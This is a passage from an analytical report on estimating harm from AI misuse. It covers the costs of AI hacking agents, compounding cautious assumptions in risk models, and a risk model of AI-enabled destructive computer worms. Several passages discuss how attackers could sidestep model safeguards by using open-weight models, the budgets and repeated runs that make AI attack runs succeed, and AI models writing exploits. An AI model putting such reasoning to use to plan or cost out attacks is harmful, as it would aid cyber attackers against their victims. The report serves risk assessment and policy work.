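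Longer attacks need more computing. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled human would take, so a task ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. Work that would take a person a week can need billions of tokens. This finding comes from software and hacking tasks, where an agent can often check whether something worked, and may not hold for other kinds of task.

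A larger budget also improves the chance of success on tasks of a given difficulty. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the average success rate. If a doubling adds five points (an invented figure), an attacker who goes from $100 to $200 per target gains as much as one who goes from $10,000 to $20,000. Attackers can therefore make up for some lack of skill by spending more, but each extra dollar spent on a target helps less than the one before.

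So far, attack runs have cost little. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although none of these models completed the 32-step attack on average. On Zero Energy, the median run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. RAND's OC1 amateur, with $1,000, could pay for five of the GPT-6.2 Astra runs or two of the GPT-6 Astra runs. These prices suggest that novices can afford enough computing to attack networks like AISI's. A software consultant quoted in the ACM article thinks novices may not be able to afford enough for advanced attacks, which may be true of attacks that need billions of tokens.

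Access may be the more serious obstacle for a novice. AISI tested the closed models with their safeguards switched off, but a member of the public would have to get past those safeguards. An attacker can avoid them by using an open-weight model, if a capable enough one exists. AISI estimated in 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyber tasks. An attacker who is willing to wait may therefore need neither skill nor much money, at least against targets that haven't improved their security in the meantime.

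Repeated attempts can also compensate for a weaker model. If Kimi K3's true success rate on the 32-step attack were 10% and each run cost $50 (an invented price), $1,000 would buy 20 runs and an 88% chance of at least one success. This assumes that the runs are independent and that defenders don't notice the failed ones. Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Here it would be $500, which an assessor can compare with an attacker's budget.

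Richer attackers would probably gain more by spreading their money over many targets than by spending it all on one. With $1 million, the upper limit for an OC3 operation, a group could pay for nearly 6,000 runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price. But it would still have to choose targets, negotiate ransoms and launder the money, and ten people couldn't do that for thousands of victims without handing much of the work to AI too.

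## What happens when several cautious assumptions are multiplied

AISI's tests of hacking agents combine three assumptions that favour the attacker: no safeguards, some initial access and no staff responding to alarms. Each is reasonable for finding out what a model can do. But if an assessor used the results to estimate harm, and also assumed a rich attacker and an expensive target, they would be multiplying five cautious numbers, and the product could be far more cautious than any one of them.

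Risk analysts call this excess *compounded conservatism* or "creeping safety". They worked out most of the theory in the 1980s and 1990s, during a long debate about pollution and cancer.

### Cancer risks from pollution

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated a pollutant's cancer risk from how much of it factories emitted, how much of that reached people, and how much cancer each unit of exposure would cause. In 1986 Nichols and Zeckhauser, in *The Perils of Prudence*, described how the agency chose high values at every step. It often assumed that plants ran at full capacity, and it treated the person most at risk as someone who spent their whole life at the most polluted spot without ever leaving. To convert exposure into cancer risk, it used results from the most sensitive strain of laboratory animal.

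Each cautious assumption may look prudent by itself, but the exaggerations multiply. Nichols and Zeckhauser point out that if a risk is the product of five independent factors and assessors set each at twice its expected value, the estimate is 32 times the expected risk. They also describe an analysis of perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, that considered only two possible values for each of three factors. The highest estimate was 35,000 times the lowest. This is a range of possible estimates rather than the size of an error, because nobody knew which combination was right, but the EPA's standard procedures would have picked a figure at the extreme end of that range.

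The clearest measurement of how cautious assumptions compound comes from Superfund, the US programme for cleaning up hazardous waste sites. Viscusi, Hamilton and Dockins (1997), in *Conservative versus Mean Risk Assessments*, examined 141 sites and found that the EPA's cautious inputs gave risk estimates 27 times as high as average inputs would have. They replaced only three inputs: the concentration of the contaminant, the length of exposure and the amount people swallowed. Overstating each one threefold would be enough to make an estimate 27 times too high. With average values, more than 40% of the sites that needed cleaning up would have moved into the range where the EPA could choose whether to act.

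### Why the product overshoots

Suppose an assessor sets every input at its 95th percentile, the level that the true value has only a 5% chance of exceeding. If the inputs are independent, their product will be above the 95th percentile of the risk, because the inputs will rarely all be that high at once. Bogen's *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (1994) points out that the gap depends on the number of inputs, how uncertain each one is, and which percentile the assessor chose.

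The gap is easiest to derive for *lognormal* inputs, whose logarithms follow a bell curve. Analysts often use this distribution for quantities they know only to within some factor. Suppose n independent inputs have logarithms with the same standard deviation, σ. Multiplying the inputs means adding their logarithms.

- The 95th percentile of a bell curve is 1.645 standard deviations above its centre. Setting every input there puts the logarithm of the product 1.645 × nσ above its centre.
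- Variances add, so the logarithm of the product has a standard deviation of only σ√n. Its true 95th percentile is 1.645 × σ√n above the centre.

The cautious product is therefore 1.645√n standard deviations above the centre, and it exceeds the true 95th percentile by a factor of

F = exp[1.645σ(n − √n)]

The table gives the results for σ = 1, where the 95th percentile of each input is about five times its median.

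| Inputs set at their 95th percentile | Percentile of the product | Chance that the truth is higher | Multiple of the true 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95th | 1 in 20 | 1 |
| 2 | 99th | 1 in 100 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 99.8th | 1 in 460 | 8 |
| 5 | 99.99th | 1 in 8,500 | 94 |

In *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Cullen (1994) compares two measures of the excess: the percentile of the product and the ratio F. They can give very different impressions because only F depends on σ. With five inputs and σ = 0.1, the product is still at the 99.99th percentile but exceeds the true 95th percentile by only about 60%. Compounding is also slight when one input accounts for nearly all the uncertainty. This helps explain why Cullen found dramatic compounding in some published assessments and much less in others.

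### Five cautious assumptions about an AI model

An AI company could easily make five cautious assumptions about a biological attack: that the attacker has plenty of money, faces no safeguards, gets everything possible out of the model (full elicitation), delivers the weapon successfully and causes the maximum damage. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Input | Average over likely attackers | Cautious value | Multiple |
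|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of making the weapon with ordinary use of the model | 1% | 10% (well-funded attacker) | 10 |
| Chance of getting past the safeguards | 20% | 100% | 5 |
| Improvement from full elicitation | None | Twice the chance of making the weapon | 2 |
| Chance of successful delivery | 25% | 100% | 4 |
| Deaths if delivery succeeds | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 |

Multiplying the averages gives 0.5 deaths per attempt, while multiplying the cautious values gives 2,000, which is 4,000 times as many. A developer could defend each of the five cautious values to a sceptical reviewer. The lognormal formula doesn't apply exactly here, because three of the inputs are probabilities and can't exceed 100%. If delivery really succeeds a quarter of the time, assuming that it always succeeds can't exaggerate the risk by more than a factor of four, but there is no such limit for the number of deaths.

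Compounding cautious assumptions exaggerates the most uncertain risks most, so it can distort how a company ranks its risks. The ranking would survive if every assessment were too high by the same factor, even 4,000. Suppose a cyber attack and a biological attack have the same expected harm, and each estimate is a product of five independent lognormal inputs. If the cyber inputs have σ = 0.3, because there are breach reports to check them against, setting each at its 95th percentile gives about nine times the expected harm. If the biological inputs have σ = 1, the same rule gives about 306 times. The biological attack then looks more than 30 times as bad as the cyber attack, only because its inputs are more uncertain.

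Nichols and Zeckhauser worried about the same effect in cancer regulation, where officials could end up controlling the lesser risk more strictly. In *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?*, a 1989 reply to such critics, Finkel accepts this objection and adds another. If an agency announces that it will always use the most alarming animal study, a manufacturer has almost no reason to pay for more studies. Similarly, if a company's assessors always assume that safeguards fail, measuring how often the safeguards hold won't improve the company's results in those assessments.

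### Caution has a direction

Assuming that an attacker has more resources can be cautious when assessing feasibility but incautious when assessing uplift, because resources raise the chance of success without the AI as well as with it. In the pollution debate, everyone agreed on which direction was cautious, since assuming a higher concentration of a carcinogen always raised the estimate of risk.

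The five assumptions affect an uplift estimate in different ways. The table assumes a baseline with no AI.

| Assumption | Harm with the AI | Harm added by the AI | Relative uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-funded attacker | Higher | Higher or lower | Usually lower |
| No safeguards | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Full elicitation | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Certain delivery | Higher | Usually higher | Unchanged, or lower if the AI helps with delivery |
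| Maximum damage | Higher | Usually higher | Unchanged |

Assuming that safeguards are removed and the model is fully elicited is cautious in every column, because it changes only what an attacker can do with the AI. This stops being true if the baseline includes other AI models, as in OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, because an attacker could fully elicit those too.

Assuming that delivery always succeeds can conceal uplift, even though it seems like the most cautious choice. If an AI raised the chance of successful delivery from 10% to 50% and did nothing else, an assessor who entered 100% both with and without the AI would find that it added no harm. Setting the damage at its maximum in both cases would likewise conceal any increase in damage due to the AI.

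A single incautious input can cancel several cautious ones. In the earlier example of equal help, the trained group gained 50 percentage points and the specialist team only 4.4. Suppose the real attackers resemble the trained group, but an assessor models the specialists, which also looks conservative, and doubles four other inputs to be safe. The doubling multiplies the added harm by 16, but choosing the specialists divides it by about 11, so the estimate is only 1.4 times the correct figure. If the assessor instead assumes a team that would have succeeded 99% of the time without AI, the gain is 0.9 points and the estimate is less than a third of the correct figure.

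On a harder task, where even specialists usually fail without help, assuming that the attackers are specialists would be cautious for both feasibility and uplift. An assessor therefore can't call an actor profile conservative in general, and has to check whether it raises or lowers the estimate that the decision depends on.

The word "conservative" can cause confusion. *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), from the British nuclear industry's Safety Case Forum, uses "conservatism" to mean "being on the safe side", such as by estimating a radiation dose higher than the best estimate. Anterola and colleagues seem to use "conservative" to mean a lower estimate of harm. They describe their cyber model as conservative about the number of attacks but "not conservative across the board", because it already includes a gain in the success rate, which raises the estimated harm. Readers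 who assumed the nuclear sense would misunderstand which way the model is likely to be wrong.

### The defence of cautious inputs

Finkel thought many critics had overstated how much multiplying cautious assumptions exaggerates the result. If each of five lognormal inputs has a 5% chance of being too low, the product has about a one in 8,500 chance of being too low. Some critics instead calculated 0.05⁵, or about one in three million, which is the chance that all five inputs are too low at once. The product can also be too low when one input is far too low and the other four are slightly high. The product is still very cautious, but it is hundreds of times more likely to be too low than those critics calculated.

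A more important argument is that the mean risk can exceed the 95th percentile. A lognormal quantity has a long upper tail, so a few very large values can pull its mean far above its median. Finkel considers three inputs that are each uncertain by a factor of 100 in either direction (σ of about 2.3). Multiplying their 95th percentiles gives about 30 times the mean risk, but the mean is about four times the true 95th percentile of the risk. A regulator who used that true percentile to correct for compounding would therefore plan for only a quarter of the expected harm.

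When uncertainty is even wider, an input's 95th percentile can fall below its mean, and multiplying more such inputs makes the result less cautious relative to the expected risk. *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, an appendix to a 1994 National Academies report on the EPA's methods, makes this point. One committee member wrote the appendix to represent those who favoured caution, and the committee as a whole didn't endorse it. The mathematics is right, but for a lognormal input σ has to exceed about 3.3, which puts the 95th percentile at more than 200 times the median.

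Such wide uncertainty is plausible for the death toll of a biological attack, which could be zero or millions, but much less so for the chance of completing a stage, which can't rise 200-fold from a median above 0.5% without exceeding 100%. So this argument supports caution about damage, and perhaps about the number of attempts, more than assuming that every attacker is rich and every stage succeeds.

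Caution can also make up for things the assessor has left out. In one of Finkel's examples, assessors used to count only the contaminated water people drank, although people may take in more of some chemicals by breathing the vapour from a hot shower. Assessments also treated everyone as equally susceptible to carcinogens, although he thought 5% of people might be about 25 times as susceptible as average. AI assessments have similar gaps. An assessor who considers one route through a stage when there are three may understate the attacker's chance by a factor of 2.7, and few assessments estimate how many new people would try an attack because AI made it easier.

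However, there is no reason to expect the two kinds of error to cancel. Finkel concedes that reaching the right answer through a series of flawed calculations is unsatisfying. In an AI assessment, exaggerating the attacker's resources is an especially poor way to make up for a missing route, because it also raises the baseline. An assessor who knows about the missing route would do better to add it.

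Multiplying cautious values overstates the result less when the inputs are positively correlated. The formula for F assumes that the inputs vary independently. If each pair of logarithms has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of their sum is σ√(n + n(n − 1)ρ) instead of σ√n. With five inputs, σ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the cautious product is at about the 98th percentile instead of the 99.99th, and is about six times the true 95th percentile instead of 94 times. With perfect correlation, it equals the true 95th percentile.

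As an example of correlation, Finkel gives an overlooked route of exposure, which could make assessors underestimate both the concentration of a chemical and the number of people exposed. Correlation is probably stronger in AI misuse, where a well-funded group is also likely to be better at evading safeguards, eliciting the model and delivering a weapon. In the example with five cautious assumptions, if all five values were true for one attempt in 1,000, those attempts alone would add two deaths to the average per attempt, four times the 0.5 that came from multiplying the averages. The cautious estimate would then be at most 1,000 times too high, rather than 4,000.

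This is the best reason not to dismiss a worst-case attacker as a set of exaggerations. But it holds only when the assumptions could realistically occur together, which is also the IAEA's rule for design basis threats. A funded attacker with a fully elicited model is realistic. It is less clear that this attacker would also be certain to deliver the weapon, since Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks failed despite the group's money.

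Assessors may also be too sure of their ranges. Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, used past physical measurements and population and energy projections to measure experts' overconfidence in their uncertainty estimates. If experts' ranges are too narrow, a value they call the 95th percentile might actually be the 85th, and the product of several such values would be less extreme than the formula implies. But overconfident experts can err in either direction. The forecasters in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial expected novices to succeed far more often than they did, with and without AI.

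Some inputs that look cautious may not be. The EPA chose the most sensitive animals it had data on, but Finkel notes that it usually had only four groups to choose from (male and female rats and mice), and humans might be more sensitive than any of them. Similarly, a company may test with the best red team it can hire, but that team may still be weaker than a determined state.

### Putting the caution in one place

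The usual remedy is to give each input a range of values and apply any caution to the result. The National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994) explains in an appendix on adding up risks that using the same upper bound for every input generally doesn't produce a meaningful bound on the total. To get one, analysts generally need a Monte Carlo simulation like SaferAI's, which gives the 95th percentile directly. If the simulation draws a type of attacker first and then draws the other inputs for that type, it also accounts for much of the correlation between inputs.

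An agency can write such a percentile into policy. The EPA's standard for Superfund sites is the *reasonable maximum exposure*. Burmaster and Harris (1993), in *The Magnitude of Compounding Conservatisms in Superfund Risk Assessments*, explain that the agency had set a target range for the cancer risk left after a clean-up, and wanted no more than 5–10% of the people potentially exposed to face a higher risk than the target. They accept that aim but argue that the EPA's guidance prescribed inputs that, combined, were much more cautious than the aim required.

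An AI regulator could easily repeat the mistake. It might require companies to keep the 95th percentile of added harm below some limit, then publish testing rules that assume a well-funded attacker, no safeguards and delivery that always succeeds. Companies that followed these rules would be held to a much stricter limit than the regulator had chosen. The limit could instead be looser if the model appeared to add little to what such a well-funded attacker could already do.

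A percentile of people is also different from a percentile of uncertainty. The Superfund standard concerns variation among the people exposed, which EPA (2004), a staff paper on the agency's methods, discusses as part of the question of whom the programme seeks to protect. For AI, an assessor might plan for an attacker stronger than 95% of those who will try, but this leaves out the strongest 5%, who could cause most of the damage. The assessor could instead plan for a level of harm that has only a 5% chance of being too low, which takes into account every attacker in the model. The 1994 appendix defends caution about uncertain science but doesn't explicitly recommend the same for differences between people, partly because scientists have less special authority to decide whom to protect. By the same reasoning, scientists should estimate how much AI helps each kind of attacker, but which attackers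 a company must guard against is largely a political question.

Nichols and Zeckhauser want to remove all deliberate caution from the estimate. In their example, scientists think there is a 90% chance that a chemical causes one cancer per 100,000 people and a 10% chance that it causes one per 10,000. They want officials to use the expected risk, which is about two per 100,000. They argue that officials who care a great deal about cancer should spend more to prevent it rather than pretend the risk is higher. Finkel replies that every summary of an uncertain number reflects a value judgement. Using the 95th percentile, for instance, in effect treats an underestimate as 19 times as bad as an overestimate. An assessor who reports both the expected harm and a high percentile lets decision-makers see how much caution they are adding.

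A simulation needs a range for each input, and those ranges may not exist. Ferson, Ginzburg and Akçakaya write in *Whereof one cannot speak* that one of the major criticisms of probabilistic risk assessment is that the distributions it needs are often unavailable. For the later stages of a biological attack, an assessor would largely be inventing them. A simulation built on invented ranges may look more scientific than a list of worst cases without being any better informed.

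Assessors can still roughly correct for the compounded caution. With five independent lognormal inputs of equal spread, setting each at about its 77th percentile puts the product at its 95th. With three inputs, each would need to be at about its 83rd. Real inputs won't fit these conditions exactly, but the calculation shows how little caution each one needs if the others are also set cautiously.

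For uplift, the assessor should also calculate the difference the AI makes to each attacker before choosing a percentile or a worst case. In the earlier example of the beginner, the trained group and the specialist team, the specialists have the highest success rate both with and without the AI, so subtracting one worst case from the other gives an uplift of 4.4 percentage points. The largest uplift for any one attacker is 50 percentage points.

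## Attacker budgets in a risk model of computer worms

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates how much AI would help five classes of attacker, from hobbyists with $1,000 to states with $1 billion. Halstead and Righetti work at GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI governance. They compared their estimates with those of cybersecurity experts and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments.

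A worm is malicious software that spreads from computer to computer by itself. Halstead and Righetti consider only worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on many machines, as WannaCry and NotPetya did in 2017. North Korea released WannaCry, apparently to raise money, and Russia aimed NotPetya at Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti put the damage at roughly $1–4 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya.

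Both worms relied on an *exploit* (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) that hackers had stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and published. It was what Halstead and Righetti call an "elite exploit", a rare kind that works against more than ten million systems without the victim doing anything. They think developing one is much harder than everything else involved in making a destructive worm.

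### What each class could develop

Halstead and Righetti define each class by the highest RAND OC level its members can reach. The last three columns of the table give the chance that an attacker could develop an elite exploit with 12 months of effort. The survey figures are medians.

| Attacker | Estimated number | Staff | Budget per attack | Authors | Experts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
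| Hobbyist hacker | About 1 million | 1 | $1,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Individual professional hacker | 10,000–100,000 | 1 | $10,000 | 0.1% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Experienced group, such as a well-known criminal gang | 100–1,000 | 10 | $1 million | 6% | 1% | 25% |
| Capable state, such as North Korea or Iran | 10–50 | 100 | $10 million | 33% | 27% | 70% |
| Top state, such as the US, China or Russia | About 5 | 1,000 | $1 billion | 95% | 94% | 95% |

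Halstead and Righetti estimate that an elite exploit costs $100,000 to $1 million to develop, nearly all of it for skilled labour. NSA analysts reportedly spent almost a year on the exploit that both worms used. Public reports don't give the size of the team, so Halstead and Righetti calculated the cost for one, three and five people, each paid $130,000 a year plus 40% for overheads. The totals are $182,000, $546,000 and $910,000 in 2012 dollars.

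An individual professional's $10,000 is at most a tenth of the cost, while an experienced group's $1 million would just cover it. But money can't be the whole explanation, because those groups are given only a 6% chance. The lowest cost estimate is also just one person's employment costs for a year, $182,000, which a hacker who works unpaid doesn't need. Such a hacker would have time, because the survey question allows every attacker 12 months, much longer than the several weeks in RAND's definition of OC2. The obstacle for most individual professionals is probably that they lack the skill of an NSA analyst.

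Known cases support this. Halstead and Righetti used an AI model to search a Google database for elite exploits that attackers had used since 2020. They found about nine, though nobody outside the project has checked the count. The exploits' developers were the US and its allies, companies that sell spyware to governments, and one independent hacker who had won several competitions.

Prices are further evidence that few people can do this work. Brokers pay $1–7 million for an elite exploit, and if even a small share of the individual professionals could make one, the extra supply would drive the price down. The model leaves out bought exploits, though a state with $10 million per attack might buy one it couldn't develop. It also leaves out stolen exploits, though both of the 2017 worms used one. These omissions probably make the baseline too low for attackers who can't develop an exploit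 but could buy one or obtain a stolen one, which would exaggerate the relative uplift from AI.

### Setting the test at individual professionals

To estimate what AI would add, Halstead and Righetti asked respondents to imagine that a study at the end of 2025 found that access to leading AI models enabled 25% of individual professional hackers to develop elite exploits within three months of full-time work. Respondents also had to assume that the models had open weights and no safeguards, though the survey asked separately about more restrictive releases.

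Individual professionals have almost no chance of succeeding without AI, which leaves plenty of room for uplift. In the risk model, AI raises their estimated success rate from 0.1% to 25%, a 250-fold relative uplift and an absolute uplift of about 25 percentage points. A real trial could detect an effect this large with about 30 hackers in each group.

The same test would have been useless for the top states, because nearly all of them can already develop elite exploits and would have passed the 25% mark without any AI. AI could raise their success rate by only five percentage points, a relative uplift of at most 1.05. Detecting a rise from 95% to 99% would take about 280 states per group, and only about five states are in this class.

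A positive result for individual professionals would also be evidence about stronger attackers. If each member of a ten-person group had an independent 25% chance of developing an exploit with AI, there would be a 94% chance that at least one of them succeeded. This is the reverse of the rule-out argument, in which a strong team's failure is evidence about weaker attackers.

### Who would attack

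For each class, Halstead and Righetti multiply the chance that its members can make a worm (c) by the chance that at least one of them would be willing to release it that year (w). Then they combine the classes:

chance of an attack = 1 − (1 − c₁w₁)(1 − c₂w₂)…(1 − c₅w₅)

Multiplying this by the damage per attack gives the expected damage. To make a worm, an attacker has to develop the exploit and do the rest of the work. The table gives estimates for the rest of the work and for willingness, in the order authors / experts / forecasters.

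| Attacker | Can do the rest, given an exploit | At least one is willing |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | 1% / 0% / 1% | 99% / 90% / 99% |
| Individual professionals | 8% / 0% / 7% | 85% / 85% / 99% |
| Experienced groups | 33% / 5% / 50% | 4% / 60% / 90% |
| Capable states | 100% / 55% / 95% | 4% / 57% / 18% |
| Top states | 100% / 98% / 99% | 3% / 35% / 5% |

All three sets of estimates include some individuals who would be willing. The evidence for this is unusually good because individuals launched between four and nine worms with destructive motives from 1998 to 2005, when computer security was much weaker. Biology has no comparable period when the technical barrier was low. However, only two of the 15 major worms from 1999 to 2008 damaged data, so many of their makers may have wanted to cause disruption or show off rather than destroy anything.

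The estimates for experienced groups range from 4% to 90%. Halstead and Righetti argue that criminals avoid attacks that attract too much attention. For example, a Ukrainian gang built the Conficker worm, which infected about ten million systems, but it spread so widely that the gang never used it for a major attack. As a rough check, Halstead and Righetti suppose that groups have the same motives as individuals but are 10 to 100 times less numerous, which gives a chance of 2–17% a year, far below the survey medians. There are hundreds of groups, and only one reckless gang or terrorist organisation would have to release a destructive worm, but none is known to have released one in order to cause widespread destruction.

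For states, the paper's low estimates rest on the risk of retaliation and of the worm spreading back home, as NotPetya did when it hit Russian companies. North Korea has less to fear from these risks, but WannaCry brought in only about $250,000, and the country has made far more from targeted thefts. The experts were much less reassured, with a median estimate of 35% for the top states, compared with the paper's 3%.

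Multiplying the medians gives a rough idea of how likely each class is to release a worm in a given year if AI makes no further progress.

| Attacker | Authors | Experts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists and individual professionals | Under 0.01% | 0% | 0.03% |
| Experienced groups | 0.1% | 0.03% | 11% |
| Capable states | 1.3% | 8% | 12% |
| Top states | 2.9% | 32% | 5% |
| Any class | 4% | 38% | 26% |

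The experts' medians attribute most of the risk to the top states, while the forecasters' attribute most of it to experienced groups and capable states. There have been two such worms since 2009, or about 13% a year, which is three times the authors' total and a third of the experts'. Two events are too few to show which total is closer, especially since both followed the same leak.

### What the AI adds

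Suppose AI raises individual professionals' chance of developing an exploit to 25% and changes nothing else. Using the paper's median estimates, the chance that one of them releases a worm rises from almost zero to 1.7% a year, because most still couldn't do the rest of the work. If the AI could also do the rest of the work, the chance would be 21%. If each worm caused $40 billion in damage (an invented figure), the AI would add about $0.7 billion of expected damage a year in the first case and about $8 billion in the second.

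Halstead and Righetti report a similar range from their full model, roughly $1–10 billion a year. They used a range of values for each input, including damage of up to $150 billion per worm, a ceiling based on scenarios from the insurer Lloyd's. They expect that an AI good enough to develop exploits would probably help with the rest of the work, since both depend on general coding ability. That wider help matters a great deal for individual professionals. The experts' median estimate is that this class has a 0% chance of doing the rest, so help with exploits alone would add nothing.

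An assessor who modelled only the top states would have found much less added risk. Using the authors' median estimates, raising those states' ability from 95% to 100% adds 0.15 percentage points to the chance of an attack, or about $60 million a year. That is less than a tenth of the smaller figure for individual professionals and less than a hundredth of the larger one. The gap depends on how restrained states are assumed to be. Using the experts' medians, the top states would add about $800 million.

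The model probably understates the danger from individual professionals in one respect. It assumes that everyone in a class is equally capable, so 25% becomes a one-in-four chance that the whole class can develop exploits. But in the imagined study, a quarter of the hackers definitely can, which would be at least 2,500 people. If there is a 15% chance that nobody in the class is willing, and willingness is unrelated to skill, the chance that nobody in the capable quarter is willing is 0.15 to the power of ¼, or 62%. The chance of an attack would then be 38% instead of 21%, assuming that the AI also does the rest of the work. Halstead and Righetti concede that a separate input for the number of attackers in each class might have been better.

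The risk model also counts only the year's first major worm, because that worm could lead to better defences or inspire copycats. So if the baseline is already 38%, as the experts' medians imply, AI can multiply the chance of at least one attack by no more than 2.6, even if it leads to dozens of attacks. The total also leaves out worms that use AI to adapt as they spread. Scientific American reports that researchers have built a prototype of such a worm in an isolated virtual environment.

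Other simplifications could make the estimate too high. The model leaves out AI's help to defenders, who could use it to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Halstead and Righetti think attackers would benefit more at first, because users take weeks or months to install fixes, but they find the longer-term effect unclear. The damage in the model is also the same whoever releases the worm. A less skilled attacker might make mistakes that stop the worm early, or lose control of it and do more harm than intended.

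Survey respondents also estimated the overall risk directly, without the model. If AI reached the level in the imagined study, the median expert estimate was a 41% chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026, and the median forecaster estimate was 15%. These are about 3.5 and 3 times the groups' baseline answers, so the baselines must have been about 12% and 5%. The two groups nearly agree on the relative uplift, but the absolute uplift is about 29 percentage points for the experts and 10 for the forecasters.

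Their answers about total damage are harder to believe. The median expert expected worms to cause $15 billion of damage in 2026 without the AI and $67 billion with it, while the forecasters' medians were $10 billion and $33 billion. Halstead and Righetti consider the baselines implausible, because damage from the two large worms since 2009 averages about $1 billion a year. If respondents overestimated both figures by the same factor, the two- to fivefold increase could still be right, but the tens of billions of dollars of added damage would be too high.

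### A small panel and newer models

The 41% and 15% come from the first round of the survey, which eight experts and 13 forecasters answered in July and August 2025. The estimates of ability and willingness in the tables come from a second round that winter, with 13 forecasters but only four experts. The experts were people the researchers could easily reach, and some had commented on drafts of the report.

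Experts disagreed sharply about whether capable states could develop an elite exploit, with some putting the chance at 1–5% and others above 50%. With four answers, the median is the average of the middle two, so two answers of 4% and two of 50% would give the reported 27%, even though no expert had given an estimate near it. A single different answer could have changed the median a lot. Individual estimates of willingness varied just as much, from close to 0% to more than 60% for every class.

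Halstead and Righetti's column isn't fully independent of the other two. For experienced groups and capable states, they moved their estimates of ability towards the survey answers because the evidence was so ambiguous, so agreement in those rows adds little confidence. The estimates for individuals and top states are more reliable because they also rest on exploit prices and known cases.

Both rounds took place before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026. The median expert expected AI to reach the level in the imagined study in 2031 or 2032, and the median forecaster in 2029 or 2030 (the report gives both years for each group). Halstead and Righetti now think these forecasts were too late. The estimates of harm may be less outdated, because respondents were assuming that AI had already reached that level. However, their baseline was the AI of 2025, and an assessor using today's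 models as the baseline would probably find less uplift.

The evidence about Mythos comes from Anthropic. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 a set of browser flaws, and the model produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total. Mythos produced 181 working exploits from the same flaws. None of the exploits Anthropic has described fully meets the definition of an elite exploit, though some come close.

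An individual professional could afford $4,000, but Anthropic's results for Mythos came from expert teams with very large computing budgets. Those results are better evidence of what a well-resourced attacker could do than of whether a quarter of individual professionals would succeed in three months. Halstead and Righetti say only that it is difficult to rule out that success rate for a model as capable as Mythos with open weights and no safeguards.

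## How far attacker parameters move other risk estimates

In the worm model, AI could add more than 100 times as much expected damage through individual professionals as through the top states. Modellers can test whether other risk models depend as heavily on the assumed attacker by running a *sensitivity analysis*, which means changing the inputs and measuring how much the output changes.

### Ways to test a risk model

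The simplest test is to change one input at a time. Suppose expected harm is the number of attempts times the chance of success times the damage, and the modeller expects 10 to 1,000 attempts a year with a 20–40% chance of success. Raising attempts from 10 to 1,000 multiplies the expected harm by 100, while raising the chance of success from 20% to 40% only doubles it, so better data on attempts would be more useful than better data on the chance of success. To test uplift this way, the modeller has to change the attacker's skill in both the case with the AI and the case without it.

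Scenario switching replaces the whole attacker, for example swapping an amateur with $1,000 for a ten-person gang with $1 million and richer victims. This keeps the combinations realistic, since money, staff and skill tend to go together, but it can't show which of them changed the result.

A modeller who runs a simulation can vary every input at once and calculate how much of the variation in the results comes from each. If the inputs are independent and lognormal, the share of input i is

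share of uncertainty = σᵢ² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the input's logarithm. An input with twice the σ of another contributes four times as much.

What makes an estimate rise can differ from what makes it uncertain. If everyone agreed that AI would triple the number of attempts, the attempts might account for most of the increase in harm but none of the uncertainty. To divide up an increase, Murray and colleagues use *Shapley values*, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result. For a product, it comes down to comparing logarithms:

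share of change = |ln gᵢ| / (|ln g₁| + |ln g₂| + … + |ln gₙ|)

where g is the number by which AI multiplies each input. If AI doubles the attempts and quadruples the chance of success, the attempts get a third of the credit and the chance of success gets two thirds.

### SaferAI's nine cyber models

Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of cyber attack, with at least one for each of RAND's five levels. They compared a baseline of negligible AI use with two levels of AI capability. The lower level matches the best test scores they could find in October 2025. At the upper level, the AI reliably solves every task in two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Attackers have unrestricted access to the AI in both cases.

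| Attacker | Attack | Expected harm with the AI of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing and invoice fraud | Higher (the largest relative rise) |
| OC2 | Data theft using bought passwords | Higher |
| OC2 | Phishing to steal logins and sell them | Higher |
| OC3 | Flooding a company's website with traffic | Higher |
| OC3 | Ransomware against small firms | Higher |
| OC3 | Ransomware against large firms | Lower |
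| OC4 | Disrupting a small power utility | Higher |
| OC4 | Disrupting a large power utility | Higher |
| OC5 | Espionage against a weapons manufacturer | Lower |

Expected harm rose in seven of the nine models, and the upper level of AI generally raised it further. That level is probably the better guide to 2026, at least for Cybench, which Anterola and colleagues list as already saturated, with a top score of about 93%.

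Neither weak nor strong attackers consistently gained more from AI. With 2025 AI, the estimated risk from amateur phishing had the largest relative rise, partly because AI could already write personalised emails and gather information about victims. The number of attacks rose most in the phishing model and in the model of data theft with bought passwords, so among weak attackers, AI may mainly make attacks more frequent. These increases are relative, so a tripling of small frauds could add less harm than a 10% rise in attacks on power grids.

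The nine models can't isolate the effect of the attacker's resources, because the target and the method change along with the tier. An OC1 amateur targets a small company's invoices, while an OC5 unit targets missile designs. If AI is good at writing emails and poor at getting past a defence contractor's security, the amateur will show more uplift than the OC5 unit even if skill and money have no effect on uplift.

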